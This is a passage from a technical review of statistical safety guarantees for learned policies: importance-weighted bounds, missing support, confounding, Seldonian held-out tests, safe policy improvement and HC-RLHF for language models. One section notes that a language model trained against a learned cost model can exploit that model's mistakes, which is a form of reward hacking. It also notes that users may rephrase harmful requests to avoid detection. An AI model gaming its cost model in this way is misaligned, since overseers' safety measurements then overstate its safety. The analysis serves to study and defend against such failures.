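The return could not be below 0, so the first two bounds add no information. Anderson's inequality uses the whole distribution of the sample and depends on the largest value observed rather than the largest possible value. Anderson's inequality requires all episodes to come from one logging policy, while the truncated version also works with several.

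A second test by Thomas and colleagues indicates roughly how much data this takes in practice. They built a simulator from the records of a large company's website and evaluated a new policy for choosing advertisements, with up to 20 choices per visitor. The old policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one about 0.086. After 2 million logged visitors, the 95 per cent lower bound for the new policy was 0.077, just enough to show an improvement. After 5 million it was 0.0803. This was feasible for a website with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, but hardly any hospital has that many records.

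*Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) avoids the sharp threshold by replacing the plain average with a smoother function that damps very large terms. Its guarantees hold even when the weighted rewards have infinite variance. If only the moment of order 1 + ε is finite, for some ε between 0 and 1, the learned policy's shortfall from the best policy shrinks at the rate n^(−ε/(1+ε)). This is the usual 1/√n when ε = 1 and the slower n^(−1/3) when ε = 1/2.

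Truncation lowers an estimate, which is safe for a lower bound on a reward. But truncating costs would make an upper bound too low, so a certifier can't just change the signs in the formula and apply it to ρc.

### Approximate bounds

Engineers often find these guarantees too conservative and use approximations. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists normal approximations, the bootstrap and empirical likelihood as the main alternatives to concentration inequalities. The simplest is the t-test, which treats the average as normally distributed and gives

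J_c(π) ≤ X̄ + t √(V/n)

where t is about 1.645 for δ = 0.05 and a large sample. In the taxi example the expected bounds are 0.022, 0.073 and 0.21, all lower than before. For C, the true cost exceeds the bound in about 7 per cent of datasets instead of 5.

This drawback looks small, but it can become much larger when an action is rare. Suppose that b takes style C with probability 10⁻⁵. About 98.5 per cent of logs of 10,000 trips then contain no harmful trip in style C. In those logs the weighted costs and their sample variance are all 0, so the t-test gives an upper bound of 0. It therefore certifies C almost every time. The empirical Bernstein inequality has M = 100,000 here, and its last term alone is about 86, so it does not certify C. That term makes the inequality look wasteful, but it protects the certifier from harm that the log was unlikely to contain.

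The bootstrap estimates the spread of an estimator by drawing n episodes from the log with replacement, computing the estimate, and repeating this perhaps 2,000 times. For δ = 0.05, the upper bound is the value that 95 per cent of the results fall below. Hanna and colleagues call bootstrap intervals "semi-safe" because they have no guarantee for a finite sample. If the log has no harmful trip in style C, no resample has one either, so the bootstrap fails in the same way as the t-test.

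Long episodes make this failure more likely. In one of the dissertation's experiments, the new policy followed one route in about half of its episodes, while the logging policy followed it with probability 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁷. That route accounted for more than half of the expected value of the trajectory-wise estimate, but it never appeared in the data. After 4 million episodes, even the better estimators' estimates had moved little towards the true value of 0.97.

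Thomas recommends combining the bootstrap with a self-normalized estimator when an approximate bound is acceptable. In his tests this gave the tightest bounds, but with few episodes it made too many errors when the new policy π was worse than the logging policy b, because the estimates stayed close to b's value. He does not consider this a serious flaw, because an estimate that leans towards b will seldom lead someone to conclude that π beats b. That reasoning does not hold when π is compared with a fixed limit instead of with b. In the taxi example b has a harm rate of 0.025, well within the limit of 0.10, so an estimate that leans towards b makes a dangerous policy look acceptable.

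*Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* notes that confidence intervals for the value of an estimated optimal policy are especially hard to construct when more than one policy is optimal. Such ties occur in the taxi example where the rider's control switches from one style to the next. A certifier can avoid the problem by fixing the policy before testing it, whether or not it is optimal.

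### When the log lacks an action

The analysis so far assumed full support. In the modified log from the previous section, b never drives in style C, so every record has weight 0 for the policy that always drives in C. The estimate and the sample variance are therefore both 0. M is also 0, because no record can have a positive weight. Every upper bound above is then 0, so C passes in every dataset.

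A certifier would probably notice that all the weights are zero, but a mixture is harder to spot. Suppose a policy drives in style C on a share q of its trips and in B on the rest. The estimate averages 0.06(1 − q), while the true chance of harm is 0.06 + 0.09q. At q = 0.5, the expected empirical Bernstein bound is about 0.046, but the true chance is 0.105. If a rider's control gradually increases the share of trips in style C, the estimated risk falls as the real risk rises. More data would narrow the margin around the estimate without correcting it.

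Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove that the error equals the expected reward of the untried actions, which the estimator counts as zero. For costs, the estimate is therefore too low by the expected cost of those actions. The paper also describes how, with rewards between −1 and 0, a learning algorithm treats untried actions as perfect, because zero is the best possible reward. Even with unlimited data, the algorithm may then choose a policy worth −0.7 over one worth −0.1 if the worse policy takes untried actions at least 60 per cent of the time.

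Research on high-confidence evaluation often treats missing support as harmless, which is right when the goal is a lower bound on return. Thomas and colleagues show that if returns are non-negative, leaving some of them out can only lower the expected estimate, so the bound stays valid, though it may be loose. The same underestimate is dangerous for an upper bound on cost, because the bound may then fall below the true cost.

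The repair is to turn the cost into a non-negative reward before weighting it. For costs between 0 and 1:

1. Let r = 1 − c, so that r is also between 0 and 1 and J_r(π) = 1 − J_c(π).
2. Missing actions add nothing to the weighted average and could only have added something non-negative, so E_b[ρr] ≤ J_r(π).
3. Use a concentration inequality to compute L, a lower bound on E_b[ρr] that holds with probability at least 1 − δ.
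4. When it holds, L ≤ 1 − J_c(π), and therefore J_c(π) ≤ 1 − L.

In longer episodes, c is the total cost divided by its largest possible value. Truncation is safe here too, because it lowers L. Thomas also recommends flipping the returns before weighting them, though his reason is that the truncated inequality works best when the long tail is at the top. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the general rule for rewards that can be negative, which is to shift and rescale them using a known lower limit, compute the bound, and transform it back.

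For a single decision, let D_π be the share of decisions in which π takes an action that b never takes in that state. Sachdeva and colleagues call this the support divergence. The expected weight is E_b[ρ] = 1 − D_π, so

1 − E_b[ρ(1 − c)] = E_b[ρc] + D_π

The repair therefore assigns every untried action the maximum cost of 1, the same worst case used in Manski's bounds. For the policy that splits its trips between B and C, this gives a bound of 0.03 + 0.5 = 0.53 before any margin is added, and the certifier does not certify the policy.

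But the repair loosens the bound when nothing is missing. Most trips are harmless, so most values of 1 − c are 1, and the weighted values vary much more than the weighted costs do. With the original log, B's variance rises from 0.66 to 9.6 and its expected empirical Bernstein bound from 0.092 to about 0.154. B no longer passes, and would need about 49,000 records for its expected bound to meet the limit. A still passes, at about 0.031.

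A certifier who knows b can often get a tighter bound by checking directly for missing actions. With one decision per episode, they can estimate D_π from the logged states and add the estimate, plus a small margin for its error, to the ordinary upper bound. When b takes every action in every state, D_π is 0 and B's bound stays at 0.092. Longer episodes make D_π harder to estimate because it depends on which states the new policy would reach, and some of those may not be in the log. The weighted average of 1 − c can be computed without identifying those states.

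Wan, Li and Wu (2026), in *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, build the worst case into a bound for single decisions with known logging probabilities. They estimate the whole distribution of rewards and can assign the lowest reward to any record in whose state b never takes the new policy's action. If r_π is the share of such records, the estimated distribution is off by at most

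(σ_π + 1) √(8 ln(8/δ) / n) + r_π

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here σ_π is the square root of the average of 1/b(π(s)|s)², counting unsupported records as 0. The same estimate also gives bounds on other measures of risk, such as the average outcome in the worst 5 per cent of cases, which the expected cost can hide. This generality has a price. In the taxi log the formula gives style A a margin of about 0.13, so at n = 10,000 even A would fail the limit. It is more useful with large logs in which a few states lack support.

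When an action is missing from the logs, the doubly robust estimator uses only its model for that action, so its error there is the model's error. The linear model from the previous section would estimate style C's harm rate at 0.09 and pass it. The self-normalized estimator divides by the sum of the weights that are present, so it ignores the missing action. For the policy that uses B and C equally, it approaches B's harm rate of 0.06. Estimating 1 − c instead of c does not help, because the self-normalized estimate of 1 − c is always 1 minus the estimate of c.

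*Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2021) proves a finite-sample lower bound that multiplies the self-normalized estimate by a factor of at most 1. The factor shrinks as the two policies diverge, so the bound penalizes missing weight. But the proof requires known logging probabilities and exactly one action with reward 1 in every state, as when a classifier has to pick the right label. Harmlessness does not meet the second requirement, because several driving styles can be harmless on the same trip.

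Kuzborskij and colleagues also discuss a popular diagnostic, the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ_i ρ_i)² / Σ_i ρ_i²

The effective sample size is roughly the number of records from π itself that would be as informative as the n records from b. In the original taxi log, it is about 9,000 for a policy that always uses style A, 900 for one that always uses B, and 100 for one that always uses C. For a policy that uses A and C equally, it is only about 400, because the hundred trips in style C carry half the total weight.

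A policy can have a large n_eff even when the log contains no trips in a style the policy uses. In the log without style C, the policy that uses B and C equally has an n_eff of about 900, the same as pure B, because only the trips in style B have any weight. The average weight is a better check. Under full support it should equal 1 apart from sampling error, and here it is about 0.5.

### Unknown logging probabilities and hidden causes

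The weights require b(a|s), the probability that the logging policy chose action a in state s. Software can store this probability with each decision, but doctors do not record it when they choose a dose. Feng, Ren and colleagues (2020) add in *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* that there may be no single logging policy, for example if the data come from a mixture of sources.

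The certifier can estimate the probabilities from the log, but any error in them can bias the estimated harm rate. If the probability of style C is estimated at 0.02 when it is really 0.01, all of C's weights are half what they should be, and the estimated harm rate is about 0.075, which is within the limit. A doubly robust estimator approaches the right answer as the number of records grows if either the probabilities or the cost model is correct. But this does not bound the error for a finite log, so it does not give a certificate at a stated δ.

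Feng and colleagues do not use the logging probabilities. They work with the function that gives the expected total return from taking an action in a state and following π afterwards. The true function satisfies the Bellman equation, in which this return equals the immediate reward plus the discounted expected return from the next step. They choose a class of functions and keep those that violate the equation on the data by no more than chance would explain. The highest and lowest returns among these functions are the confidence bounds. The same calculation with costs would give an upper bound on J_c(π). It needs no product of ratios, so long episodes weaken the bound less. But the guarantee requires the class to contain the true function. Where the log has no records, only the choice of class limits what the function can be, so the certifier must again assume some form of smoothness.

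Hidden causes are worse, because the recorded probabilities can look right. Suppose that half of all days are wet, that style C harms 5 per cent of passengers on dry days and 25 per cent on wet ones, and that a supervisor allowed C only on dry days. The log does not include the weather. Overall, b still took style C with probability 0.01, so each such trip gets a weight of 100. Because all of these trips were on dry days, the estimated harm rate is about 0.05 instead of 0.15. With 100,000 records the expected empirical Bernstein bound is about 0.08, so the certifier would almost always pass C. The average weight, which is close to 1, and the effective sample size, which is about 1,000, would not reveal the error. Using 1 − c does not help either, since C does appear in the log.

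Statisticians call the weather in this example a confounder, because it affects both the action and the outcome. This kind of confounding can't occur when software chooses actions at random with probabilities that depend only on the recorded state, but it can occur in medical records. A doctor may withhold a strong drug because a patient looks frail. If nobody records the frailty, the drug will seem safer in the log than it would be for the patients who did not receive it.

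## Algorithms that test a candidate policy on held-out data

The bounds in the previous section hold for a policy chosen without looking at the records used to test it, but engineers usually want to learn the policy from the same log. Thomas and colleagues describe algorithms that learn and test a policy using one log, which they call Seldonian algorithms. The user defines the undesirable behaviour and the accepted risk δ, and the algorithm may return an unsafe policy for at most a fraction δ of datasets.

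### Choosing a candidate and testing it

The usual design has four steps:

1. Split the log into two parts, D₁ and D₂, for example with 20 and 80 per cent of the records.
2. Use D₁ to choose one candidate policy, the one with the best estimated score among those that seem likely to pass the test.
3. Use D₂ to compute an upper bound on the candidate's cost.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is within τ, and otherwise return "No Solution Found".

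In step 2 the algorithm predicts the bound that step 3 will produce, and it inflates this prediction. The version based on the t-test measures the average and spread of the costs on D₁, computes the margin for a sample the size of D₂, and doubles that margin. A search over many policies tends to find one that looks safer on D₁ than it is, so without the inflation many candidates would fail the test.

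The guarantee does not depend on how well step 2 works. Once D₁ has determined the candidate, D₂ is a fresh sample, so the bound from step 3 is as reliable as it would be for a policy fixed in advance. A poor search leads to more refusals, but it does not raise the risk of a false certificate above δ.

Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if it relies on an approximate bound such as the t-test. In a simulated hiring problem, the version that used Hoeffding's inequality needed about 300,000 records to return a solution more than half the time. The t-test version needed about 10,000.

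### Why the log is split

The design goes back to *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), which required a new policy's return to reach a minimum set by the user. The paper explains why it splits the data with a case in which an algorithm tests two policies on the same records and returns either one that passes. If each test has an error rate of up to δ, the algorithm's error rate can be as high as 2δ. With twenty unsafe policies, independent tests and δ = 0.05, at least one would pass about 64 per cent of the time. The same problem arises if the algorithm picks the policy that looks best on a set of records and then tests it on them.

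When D₁ is small, the search can still find a policy that seems certain to pass and then fails. The 2015 method reduces this risk by searching among mixtures of a new policy π and the initial policy, which here is b:

π_α(a|s) = απ(a|s) + (1 − α)b(a|s)

It chooses α by cross-validation, repeatedly learning from some of the records in D₁ and checking the result on the others. In the taxi example, a policy that follows b on 90 per cent of trips and uses style C on the rest harms 3.7 per cent of passengers. With 8,000 test records, its expected empirical Bernstein bound is about 0.063, so it would almost always pass, unlike pure C.

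Splitting the log weakens the test. With 8,000 records instead of 10,000, the chance that style B passes falls from about 81 per cent to about 65 per cent. For style C, the last term of the bound alone is now 0.108, so C fails even if the test records contain no harmful trips.

Jiang and Li found that a doubly robust estimator can recover some of this loss. It can fit its model on D₁, which leaves all of D₂ for the test. In their mountain car experiment, it led to much larger improvements than importance sampling, mainly because tests based on importance sampling could not accept policies very different from the initial one. For policies that treat everyone above some cutoff, *CSPI-MT* (2024) tests several cutoffs and corrects for the number of tests. It does this because a single candidate often fails when the data are noisy and the gains small, which leaves the existing policy in place.

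### Student grades and insulin doses

In the first of two main experiments, Thomas and colleagues used nine entrance exams to predict the grades of 43,303 students in Brazil on a four-point scale. They defined undesirable behaviour as a difference of more than 0.05 points between the average prediction errors for men and women. Three standard methods produced differences of 0.27 or 0.28 points, overpredicting men's grades and underpredicting women's. Three versions of the quasi-Seldonian algorithm produced differences of 0.01 to 0.03 points. They always returned a solution but were slightly less accurate overall than the standard methods.

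In the same experiment, Thomas and colleagues tried two weights on a penalty for unequal errors. When they added the penalty to an ordinary regression, the difference in errors was 0.26 with a weight of 0.1 and 0.04 with a weight of 1. In the quasi-Seldonian algorithm, the same weights gave differences of 0.03 and 0.01. A user who chose the wrong weight for that algorithm would lose some accuracy or fairness, but each solution still had to pass the test.

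The second experiment simulated an adult with type 1 diabetes, using software that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials. Before each meal, the policy computes an insulin dose from two personal settings:

dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrates / CR

A physician gives a range for CF and CR, and on each logged day the patient uses a pair drawn at random from it. The algorithm considers 27 new policies, each drawing the pair from a region a quarter the size of the full range. The constraint is that low blood sugar must not become more prevalent, with δ = 0.05.

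Because this algorithm has only 27 candidates, all fixed in advance, it tests each one on the full log instead of splitting the log, and divides δ among the bounds. It then returns the passing policy with the best estimated score.

Over 200 trials, the constrained algorithm never returned a policy that made low blood sugar more common. It sometimes found an improvement with one month of data and always did with five months. Without the constraint, the same algorithm often made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalized low blood sugar.

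Good coverage helps explain why a few months were enough. Each new policy uses a quarter of the logged range, so its importance weights never exceed 4, compared with 100 for style C. Thomas and colleagues point out that if the patient had used a single pair of settings throughout, the algorithm could not have evaluated any other pair.

The constraint applied only to the outcome it specified, and the new policies slightly increased the time spent with high blood sugar. When Thomas and colleagues instead required that this time not increase, the algorithm returned "No Solution Found" on every trial. They confirmed that this was correct, because each of the 27 policies either broke the new constraint or lowered the expected return.

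### What a passed test covers

A passed test certifies only the policy tested, so when a taxi rider moves the control from 0.5 to 0.7, the algorithm has to choose and test a new candidate. The new candidate need not be π_w′. At w = 0.7 the best-scoring style is C, but the search would predict that C fails the test, so it would probably choose B, or B with an occasional trip in C. The rider gets a certified policy, though it may be slower than the one they asked for. If the company reuses D₂ for k settings, the chance of at least one false certificate can be as high as kδ. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects an earlier figure of 2δ to kδ.

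If the log hardly covers the policies that the new weights favour, the algorithm usually returns "No Solution Found". UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, a web page about the project, explains that an algorithm needs this option because users may ask for something impossible, or for very high confidence from very little data. This answer counts as safe by definition, so an algorithm that always returns it has an error rate of zero.

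A refusal is safe in practice only if whatever is used instead is safe. The taxi company can keep using b, which harms 2.5 per cent of passengers, within the limit. If b harmed 12 per cent, a refusal would leave passengers with an unsafe policy, even though the algorithm's guarantee would still hold. A service in a new city might have no existing policy. Thomas and colleagues accept that the design may not be viable where refusing is not an option.

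An algorithm can fall back on the old policy in only some situations. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) learns policies that can abstain, and lets the baseline policy decide those cases. It then tests the combined policy against the baseline on held-out data. This could suit a log that covers the new policy well in most situations and poorly in a few.

The insulin algorithm gives the user more freedom than the split design because its bounds hold for all 27 policies at once. Every policy that passes is certified, not just the one returned. A clinician who changed the objective could switch to another passing policy without a new test and without raising δ. But each extra policy tested widens the margins for all of them.

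### Learning and testing on all the records

*SNPL* describes a way to start with a long list and pay for only a short one. The name stands for safe noisy policy learning. The user chooses a goal outcome to maximize, a set of guardrail outcomes, and the largest acceptable loss on each guardrail relative to a baseline policy. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. For each policy on the list, compute a lower bound on how far it clears each guardrail, and keep the smallest of these bounds.
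2. Add random noise to this number and compare it with a threshold that is also noisy. Shortlist the policies that exceed the threshold, up to a maximum such as ten.
3. Recompute the bounds for the shortlisted policies without noise, at a slightly stricter confidence level.
4. Among those that clear every guardrail, return the one with the highest estimated goal outcome. If there are none, return the baseline.

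Adding noise takes the place of splitting the data. The method comes from differential privacy, a set of techniques for limiting how much a result can reveal about any one person in a dataset. The noise ensures that changing one record multiplies the probability of any given shortlist by at most e^ε, where ε is a small number. The shortlist therefore can't fit chance patterns in the sample very closely, and a modest correction makes it valid to test on the same records. For an accepted risk of 0.1 and the noise level used in the experiments, the corrected risk level is about 0.08.

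The main experiment used a randomized trial of text messages at a large consumer technology company. The goal was to retain more users, with guardrails that retention must not fall and message costs must not rise by more than 50 per cent. The list had 2,949 policies, and about 13,000 records were available for choosing and testing.

With samples of 12,000 records and bounds valid for any sample size, *SNPL* found a policy to replace the baseline in 99 per cent of runs. The alternatives were three ways of splitting the data and a correction for testing all 2,949 policies, and the best of them found a replacement in 34 per cent. *SNPL*'s average gain in retention was 150 per cent larger than the best alternative's, and no policy it returned broke a guardrail. Its advantage shrinks as the data become more informative. With approximate bounds and 4,000 records, correcting for all 2,949 policies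 gave a larger gain than *SNPL* did.

Approximate bounds were less reliable with small samples. With 500 records or fewer, up to 44 per cent of the new policies returned by one of the splitting methods broke a guardrail. δ does not limit the failure rate among returned policies, but a high rate is still a concern for anyone about to use one.

With *SNPL*, an operator could also change the goal, or the weights within it, and pick a different policy from those that passed, without a new test. This is because the final bounds hold simultaneously for every policy on the shortlist, and the goal outcome affects the shortlist only if it is also a guardrail. But the shortlist may not contain a good policy for the new weights.

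The method overcomes noise, which is a different problem from poor coverage. In the trial, each user had an even chance of receiving either treatment, so no importance weight could exceed 2. The proofs assume that every user has at least some minimum probability of receiving each treatment, so they don't apply to a driving style that b never used.

### Testing language models with a learned cost

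For language models, the same design can avoid importance weights. Developers often train these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, developers train a reward model to predict their choices, and further training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, collects separate judgements of helpfulness and harmfulness. It trains a reward model on the first and a cost model on the second, then trains the language model to maximize average reward while trying to keep average cost at or below 0. It gives no probability that the finished model meets this limit.

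Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a Seldonian test and call the result HC-RLHF:

1. Split the prompts into a training set and a test set.
2. Train a candidate to maximize reward while keeping an inflated estimate of its average cost within τ. The inflation is four times the t-test margin for a training batch plus twice the margin for the test set.
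3. Have the candidate answer the test prompts, score the answers with the cost model, and compute a t-test upper bound on the average cost.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is within τ, and otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The developer might then go back to the base model. This counts as safe under the theorem, but the procedure doesn't check that the base model meets the limit.

Chittepu and colleagues trained three small models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B. When the cost model classed both the HC-RLHF and the Safe RLHF answers as safe, the reward model scored the HC-RLHF answer higher 70 per cent of the time for Llama and 92 per cent for Qwen2.5. An OpenAI model also compared the two methods' answers to 100 new prompts. For Llama, it rated the HC-RLHF answer more helpful on 55 prompts and less helpful on 30. It rated the same method's answer more harmless on 46 and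 less harmless on 29. The results for Qwen2.5 were similar.

In 30 runs to check HC-RLHF's guarantee, using Qwen2-1.5B and δ = 0.1, every candidate passed the test and met the limit on a large held-out dataset. Thirty successes are just enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below 10 per cent. But since every candidate was safe, the experiment does not show how well the test stops unsafe ones. In a comparison on Llama, with a single run at each of five limits, the model trained with Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest limits, while the model trained with HC-RLHF met all five.

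These checks measured safety with the same cost model that guided the training. Holding back some prompts prevents the candidate from fitting the test prompts, but the candidate can still learn to exploit the cost model's mistakes. Chittepu and colleagues describe this problem for rewards as overoptimization, in which training keeps raising the score while the answers get worse. A learned cost can fail in the same way, because training also pushes the cost score down.

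The limit is also hard to interpret. Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model only on which of two answers is more harmful, so adding 5 to every score would fit the data equally well. Safe RLHF has extra training terms that push the scores of harmful answers above 0 and those of harmless answers below it, but HC-RLHF leaves these terms out. A certificate that the average cost is at most 0 therefore can't be converted into a rate of harmful answers.

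Even a well-calibrated cost model can become inaccurate when the weights change. Suppose it estimates the probability that an answer is harmful, and the limit on the average is 0.05. It correctly gives short answers a probability of 0.02. It also gives detailed technical answers 0.02, because the training data had few of them, but their true probability is 0.20. At the original weights, 5 per cent of answers are detailed, and the true average is 0.029. A developer then puts more weight on helpfulness, and half the answers become detailed. The true average rises to 0.11, but the measured average is still 0.02, so the new candidate passes.

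This is again a coverage problem, this time in the comparisons used to train the cost model. HC-RLHF reduces it somewhat by penalizing answers that the original model would rarely give, but a heavier weight on helpfulness reduces the penalty's relative influence. A more direct remedy would be to have people rate a random sample of the candidate's own answers and base the bound on those ratings. The test would then measure harm as people judge it, but each new weight setting would need new ratings.

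The guarantee also assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test. Chittepu and colleagues warn that harmful requests may become more common and that people may rephrase them to avoid detection. The mix could also depend on the weights, if users who choose a more helpful, less cautious setting tend to ask riskier questions.

### Errors and tampering in the log

All these tests rely on accurate records. Ozisik and Thomas (2020), in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, studied what happens when some records are false, whether through accident or tampering. They found that for several existing algorithms, even one corrupted record can cause the guarantee to be badly violated. Accidental errors are common enough. For example, sepsis research has used data from doctors' handwritten notes, which can be incomplete or hard to read.

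Importance weights are the main reason a few false records can change an estimate so much. When the taxi company evaluates style C, each harmful trip in C adds 0.01 to the estimated harm rate. If six of the 15 injury reports are missing from the log of 10,000 trips, the estimate falls from 0.15 to 0.09. A missing report for style A lowers A's estimate by only about 0.0001. In long episodes, the weights can be far larger, so one false record can change the estimate even more.

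Ozisik and Thomas measure a test's security by how much a given number of false records could raise its lower bound on a policy's return. They also propose a more robust algorithm that keeps its guarantee if the user knows the maximum number of false records. That limit has to come from outside the log, for example from an audit of how staff enter the data. Inspecting the log may not be enough, because a false record can look just like a real rare event, and rare events often matter most for safety. New preference weights that take the policy further from b increase the risk from false records, because the certificate then depends on fewer records, each with a larger importance weight.

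## Safe policy improvement: staying close to the logging policy

A held-out test accepts or rejects a policy that an algorithm has already chosen. Safe policy improvement limits the choice in advance, to policies that depart from the logging policy b only as far as the records justify. The goal is a policy π with

Pr(J(π) ≥ J(b) − ζ) ≥ 1 − δ

where ζ is the loss the user will accept. "Safe" here means not much worse than b, which need not mean that harm stays below a limit τ.

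### Changing only what the records cover

The best-known method is SPIBB, from *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017). It starts by estimating a model of the environment from the log. The estimated probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ is the share of the N(s, a) records of that pair in which s′ came next. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. List every state-action pair with no more than N∧ records, where N∧ is a threshold that the user sets.
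2. Give each listed action the same probability as b does.
3. In each state, give all the remaining probability to the unlisted action with the highest estimated value.
4. Re-estimate the values under the new policy, and repeat until the policy stops changing.

In the taxi example, suppose N∧ is 500. Style C has only about a hundred records, so its probability stays at 0.01, and the other 0.99 goes to A or B. At w = 0.7, where C scores best, the car drives in style B on 99 per cent of trips. The weighted score is higher than under b, as SPIBB is meant to achieve, but the chance of harm rises from 0.025 to 0.061.

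Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, give SPIBB's guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the value of every state falls by no more than

(4V_max / (1 − γ)) · √((2/N∧) ln(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ))

where V_max is the largest possible size of a value, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. This requires a huge number of records. One of their benchmarks uses random environments with 50 states, four actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and a single reward of 1 for reaching a goal. They tuned the threshold for performance and settled on N∧ = 10. With δ = 0.05, the formula then allows a loss of about 236, although no policy can lose more than 1. Only a threshold above 550,000 would bring the bound below 1.

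According to *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025), a binary search can find the threshold that a given ζ and δ require. The paper uses known structure in the environment to reduce the number of records needed.

### A budget for change

A fixed threshold is crude, because one extra record can turn an action from untouchable into freely adjustable. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced it with a budget. Their method, Soft-SPIBB, gives each state-action pair an error term

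e(s, a) = √((2/N(s, a)) ln(2|S||A| / δ))

and allows a policy only if, in every state,

Σ_a e(s, a) |π(a|s) − b(a|s)| ≤ ε

Quadrupling the number of records halves the error term e. Where records are few, even a small change in an action's probability uses up the budget ε. A larger version of e, with an extra factor of 2^|S| inside the logarithm, covers errors in the estimated transition probabilities.

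In the taxi example with δ = 0.05, the error terms are about 0.03 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.31 for C. With a budget of 0.04, the algorithm can move at most 29 per cent of trips from A to B, or 12 per cent from A to C.

Nadjahi and colleagues proved two guarantees. The first is that the loss is at most εV_max/(1 − γ) if π satisfies the budget and, according to the estimated values of b's actions, is at least as good as b in every state. The second drops the requirement that π look at least as good as b, but assumes that the error terms of the next state-action pairs are, on average, not much larger than the current pair's.

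Scholl and colleagues showed that this assumption can fail in very simple environments. If a state leads to n others with equal probability, its records are split among them, so their error terms are on average at least √n times as large as its own. Two successor states are enough to break the assumption once the discount factor γ exceeds about 0.71. In the random benchmark, they found no case in which it held for γ above 0.6.

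They also corrected the proof of the first guarantee, which had applied Hoeffding's inequality to values computed from the estimated model. Those values are not averages of independent observations. The corrected proof gives a bound of the same form, but it averages the returns that followed each state-action pair in the log and requires those returns to be independent. Returns from overlapping stretches of one episode generally are not independent, so a log may hold fewer usable returns than its counts suggest.

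### One constraint for each objective

Satija and colleagues extended Soft-SPIBB to several objectives with user-set weights. Costs count as negative rewards. In each state s, their algorithm chooses the action probabilities that

- maximize Σ_a π(a|s) Σ_k w_k Q̂_k(s, a)
- subject to Σ_a e(s, a) |π(a|s) − b(a|s)| ≤ ε
- and Σ_a π(a|s) Â_k(s, a) ≥ 0 for every objective k.

Here Q̂_k(s, a) is the estimated return on objective k from taking action a and then following the current policy. Â_k(s, a) is the estimated advantage of a over b, which is the extra return on objective k from taking a once and then following b, compared with following b throughout. A few extra variables replace the absolute values, which makes this a linear program that standard software can solve. The algorithm solves one for every state, updates the estimated values and repeats. A solution always exists because b meets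 all the constraints.

With a single objective, improving the score automatically satisfies the advantage constraint. With several it may not, so each objective needs its own constraint. The paper's main proposition states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every state s and every objective k,

V_k^π(s) − V_k^b(s) ≥ −εV_max / (1 − γ)

where V_k^π(s) is the expected return on objective k from state s.

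Adding objectives hardly affects the error terms, because the number of objectives, d, appears only inside the logarithm. With 100 states, four actions and δ = 0.1, going from two objectives to 20 increases e by about 11 per cent.

But each extra constraint rules out policies. Suppose the taxi company requires every policy to be at least as good as b on speed, comfort and safety. Even if the company knew all the true scores and harm rates, the rider's control could only move the share of trips in style B between about 11 and 12 per cent, with the rest in style A. Making trips any faster would cause more harm than under b, and making them any more comfortable would make them slower than under b. The limit of τ = 0.10 alone would allow style B on every trip.

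### Why the guarantee does not depend on the weights

The guarantee survives a change of weights because of what has to go right for it to hold. The required event is that, for every state, action and objective,

|Q_k^b(s, a) − Q̂_k^b(s, a)| ≤ e(s, a) V_max

where Q_k^b(s, a) is the true return from taking a and then following b, and Q̂_k^b(s, a) is its estimate. This happens for at least a share 1 − δ of datasets. When it does, the bound follows in five steps:

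1. The true difference between π and b on objective k is a sum over states. Each state contributes Σ_a (π(a|s) − b(a|s)) Q_k^b(s, a), multiplied by π's discounted number of visits to it.
2. Split each true value into its estimate and the error in that estimate.
3. The estimated part is never negative, because of the advantage constraint.
4. The error part in each state is at most Σ_a e(s, a) |π(a|s) − b(a|s)| V_max, which the budget keeps within εV_max.
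5. The discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the total loss is at most εV_max/(1 − γ).

The weights w don't appear in the event or in any of the steps. They only determine which allowed policy the algorithm picks, and the bound holds for all allowed policies at once. So a user can try a thousand settings, or choose one after studying the log, and the risk of a false guarantee is still δ. A held-out test would need a correction for these choices.

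The event also involves only the values of taking each action and then following b. The log does not have to cover the policy that is optimal under the new weights, because the budget rules out large moves towards poorly recorded actions.

Satija and colleagues state their aim in Bayesian terms, but their proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a probability over datasets. The proof also relies on the uncorrected form of the first Soft-SPIBB guarantee. Strictly, the advantage constraints should use averages of independent observed returns, but the published algorithm computes the constraints from the estimated model. Correcting this would not make the high-probability event depend on w.

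The same paper's second algorithm uses importance sampling and does depend on w. For each setting of the weights, it runs held-out tests on ten mixtures of a learned policy and b, allowing each objective a risk of δ/d. If no mixture passes, it returns b. Each new setting needs new tests on the same records, so the risk of error can add up across settings.

Even for one setting, the proof accounts for the number of objectives but not for the ten mixtures. This could raise the error rate above δ, though probably not by much, because the mixtures are so similar.

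### How much loss the bound allows

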